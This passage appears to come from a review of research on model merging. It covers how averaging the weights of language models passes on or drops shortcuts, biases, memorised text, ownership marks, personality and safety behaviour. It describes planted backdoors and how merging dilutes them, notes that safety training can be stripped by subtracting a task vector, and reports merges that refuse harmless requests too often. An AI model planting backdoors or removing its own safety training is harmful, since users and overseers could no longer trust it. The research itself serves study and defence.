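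Sigrist and Waldis trained simple classifiers to read grammatical and other linguistic properties from the activations in each model's last layer. If a classifier can tell from the activations whether a sentence is well formed, for example, the model encodes that information. The merged models often encoded more about word and sentence structure than either parent did, especially in the merges with the mathematics model. Models' rankings on the two kinds of test were only weakly correlated. A merged model can therefore hold more information than its parents without answering questions better, because merging does not train it to use that information.

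### What accuracy cannot show about behaviour

Parents trained for the same task all move towards the same correct answers but make different mistakes, so their average can beat every one of them. Most behavioural traits, such as tone and political leaning, have no correct answer. If one parent is curt and the other effusive, neither manner is an error that averaging could cancel. The gains above the midparent value in these experiments are therefore no reason to expect a merged model to be friendlier or more cautious than its parents.

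Many accuracy tests also don't require the model to write anything. Rahamim and colleagues listed eight answers and took the one the model gave the highest probability as its choice. A model that had started to refuse requests, or had picked up R1's habit of reasoning before it answers, could get the same score as one that hadn't. Hitit and colleagues tested their models without the formatting that marks the turns of a conversation, so habits that show only in conversation might not have appeared.

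MergeBench does measure a behavioural trait. Its safety tests count how often a model refuses harmful requests, and one also checks whether it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. But He and colleagues' headline score averages safety with mathematics, programming and the other skills, so a merged model that refuses fewer harmful requests can still match its rivals' score if it does a little better in mathematics.

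## Experiments on traits that only some parents have: shortcuts, biases and memorised text

A specialist's skill can survive a merge partly because the other parents already have something like it. If one parent learned an unwanted behaviour from flawed training data, the other parents don't have anything like it, so it is a cleaner test of how averaging affects a trait that only one parent has. Zaman and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind and concluded that averaging keeps what the parents share and tends to lose what they don't.

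### Planted shortcuts

Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In about a sixth of the training reviews, they inserted invented tokens and set the label by a rule based on those tokens, whatever the review said. Under the simplest rule, one token meant "negative" and another meant "positive". A second rule depended on the order of the two tokens, and a third applied only when an extra "context" token was present. They also put random tokens into a quarter of the remaining reviews without changing the labels, so that a token alone did not mark a review as altered. They trained each model until it followed its planted rule more than 95% of the time.

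Accuracy on ordinary reviews then measured the model's skill, and accuracy on altered reviews measured how much it relied on the shortcut. The correct answer for each altered review followed the planted rule, so a model that ignored the tokens and judged the wording would score about 50% (chance).

The researchers moved in steps from the model with the order rule to the model with the context rule. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed high throughout, but accuracy on both shortcuts fell sharply around the middle. Merges of three models with different shortcuts showed the same pattern, and the shortcuts were weakest near the equal average.

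The averaged model mostly behaved as if it had never learned either shortcut, which is a larger loss than blending would produce. The parent that learned a shortcut scores nearly 100% on it and the other parent about 50%, so blending would give the midparent value of about 75%. The shortcut would then be weaker but would still decide many reviews.

This happened although the merged model still contained half of the weight change behind each shortcut. A likely reason is that averaging preserves the influence of the review's wording, which both parents learned to judge, but halves the influence of a token that only one parent learned to follow. Once the token's influence is weaker than the wording's, the model follows the wording on nearly every review. The majority-vote calculation works the same way. Zaman and colleagues suggest that such step-like forgetting may also explain why merged models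 often improve on their parents.

They also averaged six models, each with a different shortcut. The merged model scored near chance on all six shortcuts and did significantly better on ordinary reviews than the individual models. By itself, this is weaker evidence against blending than the results from pairs, because with six parents the midparent value for a shortcut is only about 58%, which is hard to tell from chance. A single model trained on all the altered data combined kept most of the shortcuts, since nothing in that data contradicted them.

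To test whether merging keeps shared traits, Zaman and colleagues trained two models that both learned the context shortcut, plus one further shortcut each. In models interpolated between the two, the shared shortcut survived with a small drop, but the two unshared ones did not. Averaging kept a false shortcut because both parents had it, so it doesn't selectively remove bad habits.

### When a trait counts as shared

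Two parents can have the same score for different reasons. The simplest rule, where one token decides the label, also gives the right answer on every review that follows the context rule, so the model trained on each rule scored perfectly on the context test. A model halfway between the two parents' weights scored lower. Zaman and colleagues concluded that the parents were using different skills, and that one skill replaced the other along the line between them instead of the two adding up.

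If equal scores don't show that a trait is shared, a researcher may call it shared because it survived, which makes the rule circular. Zaman and colleagues looked for independent evidence in the weights. They used Fisher information, the estimate behind Fisher-weighted averaging, to measure the overlap between the weights that two models relied on. An overlap of 1 means that the models relied on the same weights to the same degree. For the shortcuts, they reversed the true labels of 200 reviews and added the matching tokens, so that only the shortcut could give the right answer.

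| Pair of models | Overlap for judging reviews | Overlap for the two shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Context rule and order rule | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Context rule and single-token rule | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The models relied on more similar weights for the skill they shared than for their different shortcuts, as the rule requires. But the difference was only one of degree, measured in just two pairs of models, and an overlap of nearly 0.7 means the sets of weights were far from separate.

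Song and Zheng describe a related finding by Lubana and colleagues that two models work by similar mechanisms if the loss stays low on the straight line between them. Zaman and colleagues' pairs of models show that whether the loss stays low depends on the inputs. The line can have no loss barrier for ordinary reviews but a high one for reviews that contain the tokens.

### Gender and age bias

The second set of experiments used less artificial traits. Zaman and colleagues trained BERT to classify tweets for which they knew the author's gender and age group. In one training set, men had written 80% of the tweets with the positive label and women had written 80% of the others. In another, the labels were equally imbalanced between young and old authors. The model trained on the first set became biased by gender, and the model trained on the second became biased by age.

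They measured bias in two ways: how differently the model labelled tweets from the two groups, and how much its rate of correct answers differed between them. On both measures, zero means no bias. The table shows their results beside a blending estimate, which is the biased parent's score multiplied by that parent's share in the merge. The estimate is a minimum because it assumes the other parent had none of that bias.

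| Bias | Biased parent | Its share in the merge | Blending estimate | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, difference in labels | 0.185 | 0.3 | 0.056 | 0.063 |
| Age, difference in correct answers | 0.088 | 0.3 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Gender, difference in labels | 0.122 | 0.6 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| Gender, difference in correct answers | 0.081 | 0.6 | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Zaman and colleagues' headline result, a reduction of up to 68%, comes from the second row, where the biased parent had a share of 0.3. Blending alone could produce a reduction of 70% there, so the age results are what we would expect from blending. The difference in labels by gender fell further than that, but one of four comparisons is weak evidence for any effect beyond blending.

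Averaging worked fairly well as a way to reduce bias. It lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point, while INLP, an established method that removes information about an attribute from a model's internal representations, lowered it by 8 points when applied to age. Training one model on both sets of tweets gave higher accuracy and less gender bias than merging, but more age bias. Zaman and colleagues chose the shares based on measured bias, which requires demographic data. They also acknowledge that merging brings in the other parent's bias, so a model that was biased by age gains some gender bias.

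### Memorised news articles

A language model trained repeatedly on the same text can learn to reproduce it, which is a privacy risk if the text contains personal details. Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on sets of 3,000 news articles, with 1,000 articles common to all the sets. Their memorisation score compares how well a model predicts a text with how well the original GPT-2 predicts it. The original scores 1, and lower values mean more memorisation.

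Each fine-tuned model scored about 0.22 on its own articles. After a merge of three models, the score was 0.66 on each parent's private articles and 0.24 on the shared ones. This broadly fits the rule, since the merged model kept nearly all of its memory of the shared articles and much less of the private ones. Some memory of the private articles remained, because the merged model still predicted them better than the original GPT-2 did, even though it was worse than the original on articles that no parent was trained on.

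They repeated the experiment with BERT and with different numbers of parents. They report every parent's score on every set of articles, so the midparent value can be calculated exactly. The table gives this value for the first parent's private articles.

| Parents | GPT-2: midparent | GPT-2: merged | BERT: midparent | BERT: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.199 | 0.194 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 0.66 | 0.215 | 0.212 |
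| 4 | 1.17 | 0.76 | 0.223 | 0.234 |

The BERT results are among the closest matches to blending in any merging experiment. Each time, the merged model scored within about 5% of the average of its parents' scores, although the range between a parent that had seen the articles and one that hadn't was only 0.15 to 0.25.

The merged GPT-2 models remembered more than blending predicts, the opposite of what happened to the shortcuts. Part of the difference probably comes from reduced overfitting rather than memory. The GPT-2 parents had learned their own articles at the expense of predicting others, and they scored about 1.5 on each other's articles. Averaging undid some of that damage, which improved the merged model's predictions for all news text, including the private articles.

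More training made the parents memorise far more but hardly changed how much the merged model remembered of their private articles. When training went from 5 to 20 passes over the data, the parents' score on their own articles fell from 0.39 to 0.10 (lower means more memorised), while the merged models' score on those articles went from 0.68 to 0.70. On the articles all the parents had read, the merged model's score fell from 0.40 to 0.13, so it did inherit the extra memorisation of shared text.

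Zaman and colleagues propose splitting a dataset, training one model on each part, and merging the models, so that the result memorises less of any text that occurs in only one part. Their merged model scored 0.66, against 0.32 for a GPT-2 trained on all the articles together, where a higher score means less memorisation. A score of 0.66 would still be too low to guarantee that a private record is gone.

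### Repeats with images and larger language models

Zaman and colleagues note that they tested only BERT and GPT-2, both small by current standards, and only weighted averages. Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, ran a similar test on image models. They trained a network to recognise small photographs, then fine-tuned copies on photographs, about half of which had an added patch of 5 by 5 pixels. For some copies the patch's colour indicated the right answer, and for others its noise pattern did. The copies scored above 98.5% when their own kind of patch was present, while the base model scored 61.3% on plain photographs.

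Accuracy on both cues fell steeply between a copy that had learned the colours and one that had learned the noise patterns. Accuracy stayed high, with a slight dip in the middle, between two copies that had both learned the colours. Accuracy on plain photographs barely changed. These results agree with those on film reviews.

Hess and colleagues also fine-tuned one network on the two cues in succession and averaged its earlier and later states. This preserved more than averaging copies trained in parallel, and accuracy on plain photographs rose to 62.7%, higher than that of either parent. The two states shared more training because the later one was trained from the earlier one. Cues that only one state had learned still faded quickly.

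For larger language models the evidence is less direct. The first half of the rule, that merging keeps what parents share, has good support. He and colleagues also tested their merged specialists on general questions outside the specialists' fields, and found that merging helped retain the base model's knowledge, which all the specialists had inherited. Merging methods that kept the merged model close to the base model retained the most of that knowledge, and DARE retained less.

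*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) indirectly tested the second half of the rule by averaging the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model with a descendant specialised in programming. The base model still had some abilities that the descendant had lost, so averaging might have restored them. The paper reports that it restored little and caused moderate new losses. This fits the rule, but the paper suggests that the two models had drifted unusually far apart, in which case the merge may have failed for a more general reason.

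Other results on language models contradict the second half of that claim. Some of the single-answer corrections that Rahamim and colleagues merged survived nearly every time, even though each was in only one adapter. Merges of DeepSeek's models wrote R1's closing marker once R1's share was slightly more than half, even though the other parent never wrote it.

### Planted hidden behaviours

Security researchers have tested whether averaging loses traits that only one parent has, because if it does, it should also remove a backdoor planted in one parent. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular cue, then gives an answer that an attacker chose. Someone who downloads a model usually can't see its training data, so they can't check for this.

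Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, tested this on BERT models that judged film reviews. They planted backdoors using five methods and measured how often reviews with the cue got the attacker's answer. The rate averaged 95% in the backdoored models. A clean model gave that answer 18% of the time because it misjudged some reviews. The table compares their averages over the five methods with blending estimates, which assume that every other parent gave the attacker's answer as often as the clean model did.

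| Other parents in the merge | Share of the backdoored parent | Merged model | Blending estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clean model trained on the same reviews | 1/2 | 51% | 57% |
| One clean model trained on other reviews | 1/2 | 72% | 57% |
| Two clean models trained on other reviews | 1/3 | 39% | 44% |
| Three clean models trained on other reviews | 1/4 | 26% | 38% |
| One clean model and four with different planted behaviours | 1/6 | 23% | 31% |

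When the parent with the planted behaviour had an equal share of the merge, the behaviour was about as common as blending predicts, or more common. With smaller shares it was rarer, and with six parents the merged model came within five points of the clean model. The rate dropped more steeply than blending predicts as clean parents were added. This is expected if the parents' influences compete and the minority loses, and Arora and colleagues also attribute the drop to the planted pattern becoming a minority.

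Individual methods varied a good deal around these averages. After a merge with one clean model trained on the same reviews, the rate ranged from 35% to 66% across methods. The merged models' accuracy on normal reviews stayed near 93%.

Averaging the five backdoored models without a clean parent still cut the rate to 26%, because each planted behaviour was present in only one of them. In tests on Llama 2 and Mistral, language models with 7 billion weights each, merging six adapters reduced the rate from about 95% to 17%.

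Later work by Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, is more cautious. It notes that averaging usually needs three to six related models to suppress a planted behaviour, and that it protects less well if several of them have the same one. This fits the other half of Zaman and colleagues' rule, that merging tends to preserve traits the parents share. A user who doesn't know where the parents came from therefore can't rely on averaging alone.

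Li and colleagues propose merging models by swapping whole parts of the network between them instead of averaging their weights. They argue that a planted behaviour follows a path through particular parts, and that this path is rarely in the same place in different backdoored models, so combining parts from several parents breaks it. In a simulation of 1,000 two-layer networks, averaging moved the outputs away from the planted pattern, and swapping moved them further. Copying weights unchanged can therefore destroy a trait more thoroughly than averaging them, so a model that inherits weights intact doesn't necessarily inherit the behaviour they produced.

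Planted behaviours can still pass through a merge. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) warns that developers who merge other people's models may spread these behaviours, and that few defences exist specifically for merging. It also reports that when two models fine-tuned from the same base are averaged, the merged model's features in each layer are close to the average of its parents' features. If so, where the merged model's behaviour is not a blend of its parents' behaviour, much of the difference probably arises late, when the network turns the blended features into a single answer.

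### Ownership marks

Developers sometimes build a mark into the models they release so they can prove later that a model is theirs. This mark is a private trait that its owner wants preserved. In *Have You Merged My Model?*, Cong, He and colleagues (2024) merged a marked version of Llama 2's chat model with an unmarked model specialised in mathematics. Both had 7 billion weights and the same base model.

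Cong and colleagues tested two kinds of mark, a fingerprint and a watermark. A model with the fingerprint gives a fixed reply to each of eight secret prompts. A model with the watermark works normally if the user rounds its weights to save memory, but at full precision it answers everything with a sentence about the watermark. The table shows how often they detected each mark after plain averaging. If the merged model blends its parents' behaviour, the detection rate should be about equal to the marked parent's share of the average.

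| Share of the marked parent | Fingerprint detected | Watermark detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 44% |

The fingerprint went from absent to complete as the marked parent's share of the merge rose from 0.3 to 0.6, and the watermark appeared only when the marked parent made up most of the merge, so neither grew in proportion to that share. The fingerprint was tested with only eight secret prompts, and its intermediate values correspond to three and six correct replies, so each reply may have switched on at a different share. The watermark depends on keeping weights within narrow rounding intervals, which may be why mixing in even a little of another model removed it.

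The fingerprint is an exception to "unshared is forgotten", since the other parent had no trace of it and six of the eight replies survived an equal average. Zaman and colleagues' shortcuts disappeared in an equal average. In their experiment, unlike in the fingerprint experiment, the other parent was well trained to answer the altered reviews from their wording, and this competed with the shortcut. Whether an unshared trait disappears thus seems to depend on how the other parents respond to the same inputs as well as on how many parents have the trait.

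The merging method also matters. With TIES, the whole fingerprint survived at a share of 0.3 and half of it at 0.1. TIES doesn't dilute private changes as an average does, so this result is weak evidence about blending. In every merge that kept both parents' skills reasonably well, the fingerprint remained but the watermark was too weak to prove ownership, so Cong and colleagues concluded that fingerprints resist merging and watermarks don't.

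Another kind of watermark slightly favours certain words, which leaves a statistical signal in everything the model writes. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues found in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) that existing watermarks for openly released models did not survive common modifications, including merging. Researchers have designed other marks to withstand merging, including the fingerprints in *MergePrint* (2024) and the text watermark in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026).

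Scharff and colleagues tested a case in which the parents share a watermark. They watermarked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then fine-tuned copies of it on German and on mathematics. Before any merging, fine-tuning cut detection from about 98% of texts to between 15% and 25% in a copy's own subject, and to between 28% and 40% elsewhere. When they merged the German and mathematics copies, an ordinary watermark did not reliably recover. The watermark designed for merging did, and the merged model's texts were easier to identify than those of either parent. Both copies had inherited the watermark from the same base model, and fine-tuning had probably damaged it differently in each, so averaging could cancel part of the damage.

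## Experiments on personality, values and safety

Friendliness and caution come in degrees, unlike a planted shortcut or fingerprint, which a model either has or lacks. Such traits are therefore the most likely to blend in a merged model. Several do come out close to the average of the two parents, but the tendency to refuse harmful requests often doesn't.

### Personality

*Personality Vector* fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on 10,000 dialogues that showed a high or low level of one Big Five personality trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism). Fine-tuning shifted the questionnaire scores considerably. For agreeableness, the base model scored 4.24 out of 5, the copy trained to be agreeable 4.69, and the copy trained to be disagreeable 1.33.

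They then added each copy's task vector $\phi$ back to the base model at different strengths:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\phi=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{copy}}.$$

For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the merged model is a weighted average of the base model and the copy. Across 20 strengths from 0.1 to 2.0, the correlation between $\alpha$ and the trait's score was above 0.9. The merged model scored between its parents at strengths below 1 and showed the trait more strongly than the copy at strengths above 1. At a strength of 1, the disagreeable model wrote that it cared only about people who could be useful to it, and at 2 it described the reader as a pawn. It remained able to follow instructions.

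A correlation above 0.9 doesn't prove that the score moves in a straight line. If a trait switched abruptly from low to high in the middle of the range, the correlation would still be 0.87. The S-shaped curve from the invented greeting example, where the logit is $12\alpha-6$, gives 0.96. So the result rules out a single sudden switch but can't distinguish blending from a gentle S-curve. With that reservation, single personality traits are among those that land near the midparent value.

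Combining traits worked less well. The researchers added five task vectors at once, one per trait, in all 32 combinations of high and low and at strengths from 0.1 to 0.4. At 0.2, the sum equals a plain average of the five copies. The correlation between strength and score averaged 0.58, ranging from 0.42 for neuroticism to 0.69 for conscientiousness. A prompt describing the desired personality did better, at 0.83.

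The researchers attributed the drop in correlation to overlap between the task vectors. Every copy had learned to hold the same sort of conversation as well as its own trait, and thinning out the vectors with DARE raised the correlation to 0.65. Part of the drop may simply come from noise in the scores, which matters more at strengths up to 0.4 because they move the scores less than strengths up to 2.0. The researchers couldn't use higher strengths because the models became worse at following instructions once the five strengths added up to more than 2.

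*Personality Vector* also claims that subtracting a low-trait vector raises the trait, but its results show the reverse. Subtracting the vector for low agreeableness lowered the agreeableness score from 4.24 to 3.60, and the scores for the other four traits fell too. Many of these models began to answer that, as an AI, they had no feelings. The subtraction probably removed some of the general ability to talk like a person, which all ten copies had learned.

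### Soups of models trained on different rewards

Developers often train a language model with a reward, a score for how good each answer is. Rewards for helpfulness and caution can conflict, and people disagree about the right compromise. Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, address this by training one model per reward and averaging the models' weights, with each model's share reflecting how much its reward should count.

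Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* that the aim is to reach the Pareto frontier, the set of compromises where no reward can rise without another falling. Without merging, each compromise would need its own training run. Song and Zheng describe personalised soups, a method by Jang and colleagues, also from 2023, that lets individual users choose the mixture that suits their values.

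Both methods work as intended only if behaviour changes fairly smoothly with the shares. If caution appeared abruptly at a certain share, a user who asked for slightly more of it might get no change or a model that behaves very differently. Exact blending would be enough for the user but not ideal, because it would put every soup on the straight line between the parents' scores, and the best possible compromises may lie above that line.

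### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Yang and colleagues tested how well merging balances helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They fine-tuned five copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of better and worse answers. They trained three copies for one goal each, one for helpfulness and honesty together, and one for helpfulness and harmlessness together. They did the same with Mistral-7B-Instruct, then merged each set of five using twelve recipes.

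Midparent values can be calculated from their scores. The table compares these with the plain average of the five parents, assuming equal shares. Higher scores are better throughout. The helpfulness score averages eight tests, mostly of mathematics, knowledge and programming. The honesty test checks for invented facts. One harmlessness test measures how safely a model responds to harmful requests, and the other measures how well it avoids refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

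| Trait | Llama parents | Midparent | Merged | Mistral parents | Midparent | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 58.8–59.9 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 40.6–42.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 |
| Honesty | 53.3–56.0 | 54.7 | 57.8 | 50.6–65.2 | 59.3 | 60.6 |
| Safe responses | 89.8–92.4 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 74.8–85.4 | 80.6 | 81.5 |
| Avoiding needless refusals | 22.0–58.9 | 38.1 | 41.5 | 60.8–86.1 | 74.9 | 72.9 |

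All four Mistral results are within 2 points of the midparent value, even though the parents differed by almost 15 points on honesty and by 25 on needless refusals. Llama's parents were also far apart on needless refusals, and the merged model scored 3.4 points above their midparent value. These results are good evidence for blending in total scores, though individual answers could still have switched from one parent's to the other's at different mixing shares. Only Llama's honesty score fell outside the parents' range.

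Yang and colleagues' harmlessness score averages two tests, one for safe responses and one for avoiding needless refusals. Their own recipe, RESM, splits each layer's weight changes into components and rescales them before merging. It raised the Llama model's combined score from 59.1 to 79.6. The gain came entirely from refusing fewer harmless requests, which raised the score for avoiding needless refusals from 27.0 to 69.3. The score for safe responses fell from 91.2 to 89.9. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) had earlier found that existing merging recipes did not resolve the conflict between refusing too little and refusing too much.

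The evidence that merging beats training one model on all the data is mixed. Yang and colleagues measured the average relative gain over the original model on the three goals. On Llama, plain averaging gained 7.4%, training on the best data mix gained 10.2%, and the merging method RESM gained 15.0%. On Mistral, the gains were 0.04%, 1.5% and 3.4%. Plain averaging was therefore an easy way to blend the parents' values, but it did no better than careful training on mixed data, and the merging methods that did better weren't plain averages.

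### Five traits along one line

The five parents in that study had received similar kinds of training. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged much more different parents, a base model that has only learned to continue text and the developer's official version, fine-tuned to follow instructions and behave safely. They varied the instruction-tuned parent's share in steps of 0.1, mostly using SLERP. Plain averaging gave similar results on the accuracy tests.

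The table shows part of the series for Gemma-3-12B, a model with 12 billion weights. Overconfidence is the average gap between how confident the model is in its answers and how often they are right, measured on hard knowledge questions. On ToxiGen, the toxicity test, a higher score is safer. The last column shows the share of correct answers to questions about hazardous subjects, so a lower score is safer.

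| Share of the instruction-tuned parent | Overconfidence | Follows instructions | Knowledge questions | Toxicity test | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 19.4% | 42.4% | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 35.5% | 44.1% | 43.2 | 57.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 47.5% | 44.1% | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 55.5% | 43.2% | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 76.2% | 41.4% | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 77.1% | 39.8% | 86.4 | 56.4 |

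Overconfidence is one of the clearest cases of blending in any merging experiment. Up to equal shares, it stays within 0.015 of the straight line between the parents, then falls slightly below it. Instruction tuning had made the model far more confident but no more accurate, and averaging removed the excess confidence almost in proportion. Instruction following also blends fairly well. At equal shares it is 47.5%, compared with the parents' average of 48.2%, and it is never more than 6 points off the line.

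Merging raises accuracy on knowledge questions above that of both parents, as it often does for skills when the parents share most of their training. The best merged model also beat both parents on a test of how well a model predicts the way groups of people answer questions, scoring 20.4 against 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the instruction-tuned model. Hu and colleagues argue that the merged models represent uncertainty better because they no longer put almost all their probability on one answer.

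The toxicity score behaves differently. Blending predicts a score of 82.1 for a merged model with 10% base weights, but the actual score was 58.2. Adding 10% of the base weights therefore removed about two-thirds of the difference between the parents. Hu and colleagues found the same sudden drop in Qwen2.5-7B, from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below the base model's 60.3. If this is a real effect of merging, the trait either switches when the other parent's share is above 0.9 or follows the base model for most of the range.

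The drop is suspiciously large, though. The Gemma model's ability to follow instructions barely changed over the same step, and the drop occurs at the same point in both families of models. Testing the official models differently from the merges could produce this pattern. The researchers didn't test any shares between 0.9 and 1, where a real effect should show up as a steep but continuous fall.

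Hazardous knowledge hardly changed, probably because most of it was already in the base model and so in both parents. Hu and colleagues conclude that a merge with the base model is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Their results don't fully support this. The merged Gemma models scored up to 2.6 points higher than the base model on hazardous knowledge, and the merged Qwen models scored 1 to 2.5 points lower on the toxicity test. These differences are small, but averaging doesn't guarantee that they always will be.

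Hu and colleagues also tried strengths above 1, as in the personality experiments, and the model's score for following instructions dropped from 75.4% at a strength of 1.1 to 10.3% at 2.0. A personality vector comes from fine-tuning on 10,000 dialogues. Instruction tuning changes far more of a model's behaviour, so doubling its weight changes is probably a much bigger step than doubling a personality vector.

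### Whether one unsafe parent outweighs the rest

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024) shows that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety, according to Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, describe a stronger result, in which a single misaligned parent can dominate the merged model's safety behaviour while the merged model's scores on ordinary tasks hardly change. They add that merges of individually safe models can also be unsafe.

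Blending alone would cause a serious loss of safety when one parent is unsafe. If three parents refuse 90% of harmful requests and a fourth refuses none, an equal blend would refuse 67.5%. Only a refusal rate clearly below that would show that the fourth parent has more than an equal share of influence.

The evidence on this stronger claim is mixed. If the toxicity drop that Hu and colleagues found is real, a parent without safety training can harm safety far more than its share of the merge would suggest. In Yang and colleagues' Mistral merge, however, the merged model scored 81.5 on safe responses, slightly above the midparent value, even though the least safe of its five parents scored 74.8. The backdoor experiments also count against the claim, because clean parents usually overrode a single backdoored one as their number grew.

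The majority-vote calculation suggests why one bad parent sometimes wins. There, three parents with logits of +6 outvoted one at −6, and the merged model showed their habit 95% of the time. Suppose instead that the habit is refusing harmful requests and that the three safe parents have logits of only +1.5, which still makes each of them refuse 82% of the time. The merged logit is then

$$\frac{1.5+1.5+1.5-6}{4}\approx-0.4,$$

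and the merged model refuses 41% of the time, although blending predicts 61%. On this account, a bad parent spoils the bunch when the good ones refuse only by a narrow margin. A high refusal rate doesn't reveal that margin very well, so two sets of parents with similar safety scores could give quite different merges.

### A merge that refuses too much

Choudhary and colleagues found the reverse case, in which a parent that usually refused outweighed one that almost never did. They fine-tuned two specialists from Gemma-3-1B-IT, a model with a billion weights. The first learned to grade how harmful medical requests were on a four-point scale, and the second learned to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. They merged the two in equal shares, using four recipes. The table shows the results for the plain average.

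| Behaviour | Base model | Grading specialist | Refusal specialist | Midparent | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades harm correctly | 0.3% | 77.0% | 0.8% | 38.9% | 12.7% |
| Refuses harmful requests | 28.7% | 0.8% | 88.0% | 44.4% | 81.1% |
| Answers harmless requests | 92.9% | 100.0% | 73.8% | 86.9% | 81.0% |

The merged model kept nearly all of one parent's refusals and lost most of the other's grading, the outcome listed as dominance. The refusal specialist also lowered the share of harmless requests that the merged model answered. SLERP gave almost the same results as averaging. TIES and DARE with TIES preserved even less of the grading, below 1%.

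Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the size of the weight changes. The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so they didn't oppose each other. But the refusal specialist was trained on about 29 times as much data, and its weight changes were four to five times as large in every layer. Merging in equal shares halves both sets of changes, so the refusal changes in the merged model were still at least twice as large as the original changes in the grading specialist.

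To test this, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal specialist on as many examples as the grading specialist had. On its own it now refused 77.0% of harmful requests. The plain average refused 58.8%, still well above the midparent value of 38.9%, and graded only 10.5% correctly. They interpreted all the reruns together as support for their explanation, partly because DARE with TIES now preserved more of the grading (20.0%) and much less of the refusal (29.2%). However, grading did not improve under plain averaging.

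The base model's behavior may explain the rest. It already refused 28.7% of harmful requests, so half of the refusal training could be enough to make it refuse many more. It gave a correct grade only 0.3% of the time, so far below the 25% expected from guessing that it probably didn't answer in the required form at all. Half of the grading training may not have been enough to teach it that form. This would agree with Rahamim and colleagues, whose single-answer corrections survived merging best when the base model was already close to the right answer. This explanation is an inference from one pair of parents and a very small model.

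Choudhary and colleagues also looked for the attention heads, the components that pass information between words, that each specialist needed. They did this by switching heads off until performance suffered. The merged models needed between 49% and 65% of the heads that the grading specialist relied on, yet none of them graded more than 12.9% of requests correctly. So a merged model can rely on many of the same components as a parent without inheriting its skill.

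### Recipes built to preserve safety

Several research groups have designed merging methods to protect safety. One is SafeMERGE, by Djuhera and colleagues, which Song and Zheng describe as merging layers selectively. According to Roy and colleagues, it compares a fine-tuned model's layers with those of a safe model and reverts the ones that deviate.

Roy and colleagues' own recipe, AlignMerge, starts with a safe, instruction-tuned model as an anchor and searches for the best change $\delta$ to its weights. Three penalties guide the search. The first grows as the merged model moves away from the specialists. The second grows as $\delta$ changes the weights in directions that matter for safety, which the method estimates using Fisher information. The third applies only if the merged model's safety score falls below a set minimum.

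A simplified version with one weight shows what the second penalty does. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the specialists' average change to the weight, $g$ its importance for their tasks, $f$ its importance for safety, and $\mu$ the strength of the penalty. Minimising

$$g(\delta-\bar\Delta)^2+\mu f\,\delta^2\qquad\text{gives}\qquad \delta=\frac{g}{g+\mu f}\,\bar\Delta.$$

If the weight has no importance for safety, $f=0$ and the merged model gets the full average change. With $g=1$, $\mu=1$ and $f=9$, it gets only a tenth of that change and stays close to the anchor. AlignMerge blends the specialists where safety isn't affected and stays closer to the safe anchor elsewhere. Because it is designed to produce this pattern, its success is little evidence of what plain averaging does.

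Roy and colleagues report results for five model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2. AlignMerge did better on safety measures than Fisher-weighted averaging, TIES and SafeMERGE, and it matched or beat the best specialist on instruction following, reasoning and helpfulness. When they removed the second penalty, the merged model drifted much further in the safety-related directions. One of their main measures is the Alignment Quality Index, which measures how cleanly a model's internal activity separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. AlignMerge's third penalty uses the same index, so some improvement on it is to be expected. The lower toxicity and the improvement in another model's ratings of the answers are more independent evidence.

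Song and Zheng warn that someone could also use safety arithmetic to recover an unsafe model, by subtracting the task vector of safety training from a safe one.

### Faithful reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at the answer. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned separate models to do well on several measures of faithfulness. They used Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 4 to 8 billion weights.

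Four of the measures alter the model's written reasoning and check how its confidence in its original answer changes. One cuts the reasoning short, one inserts a mistake, one replaces the text with meaningless filler, and one rephrases it without changing its meaning. Training a model for one of these measures often failed to improve it on the others. It improved on another measure in 45 of 72 comparisons with one set of test questions and in 51 of 72 with the other.

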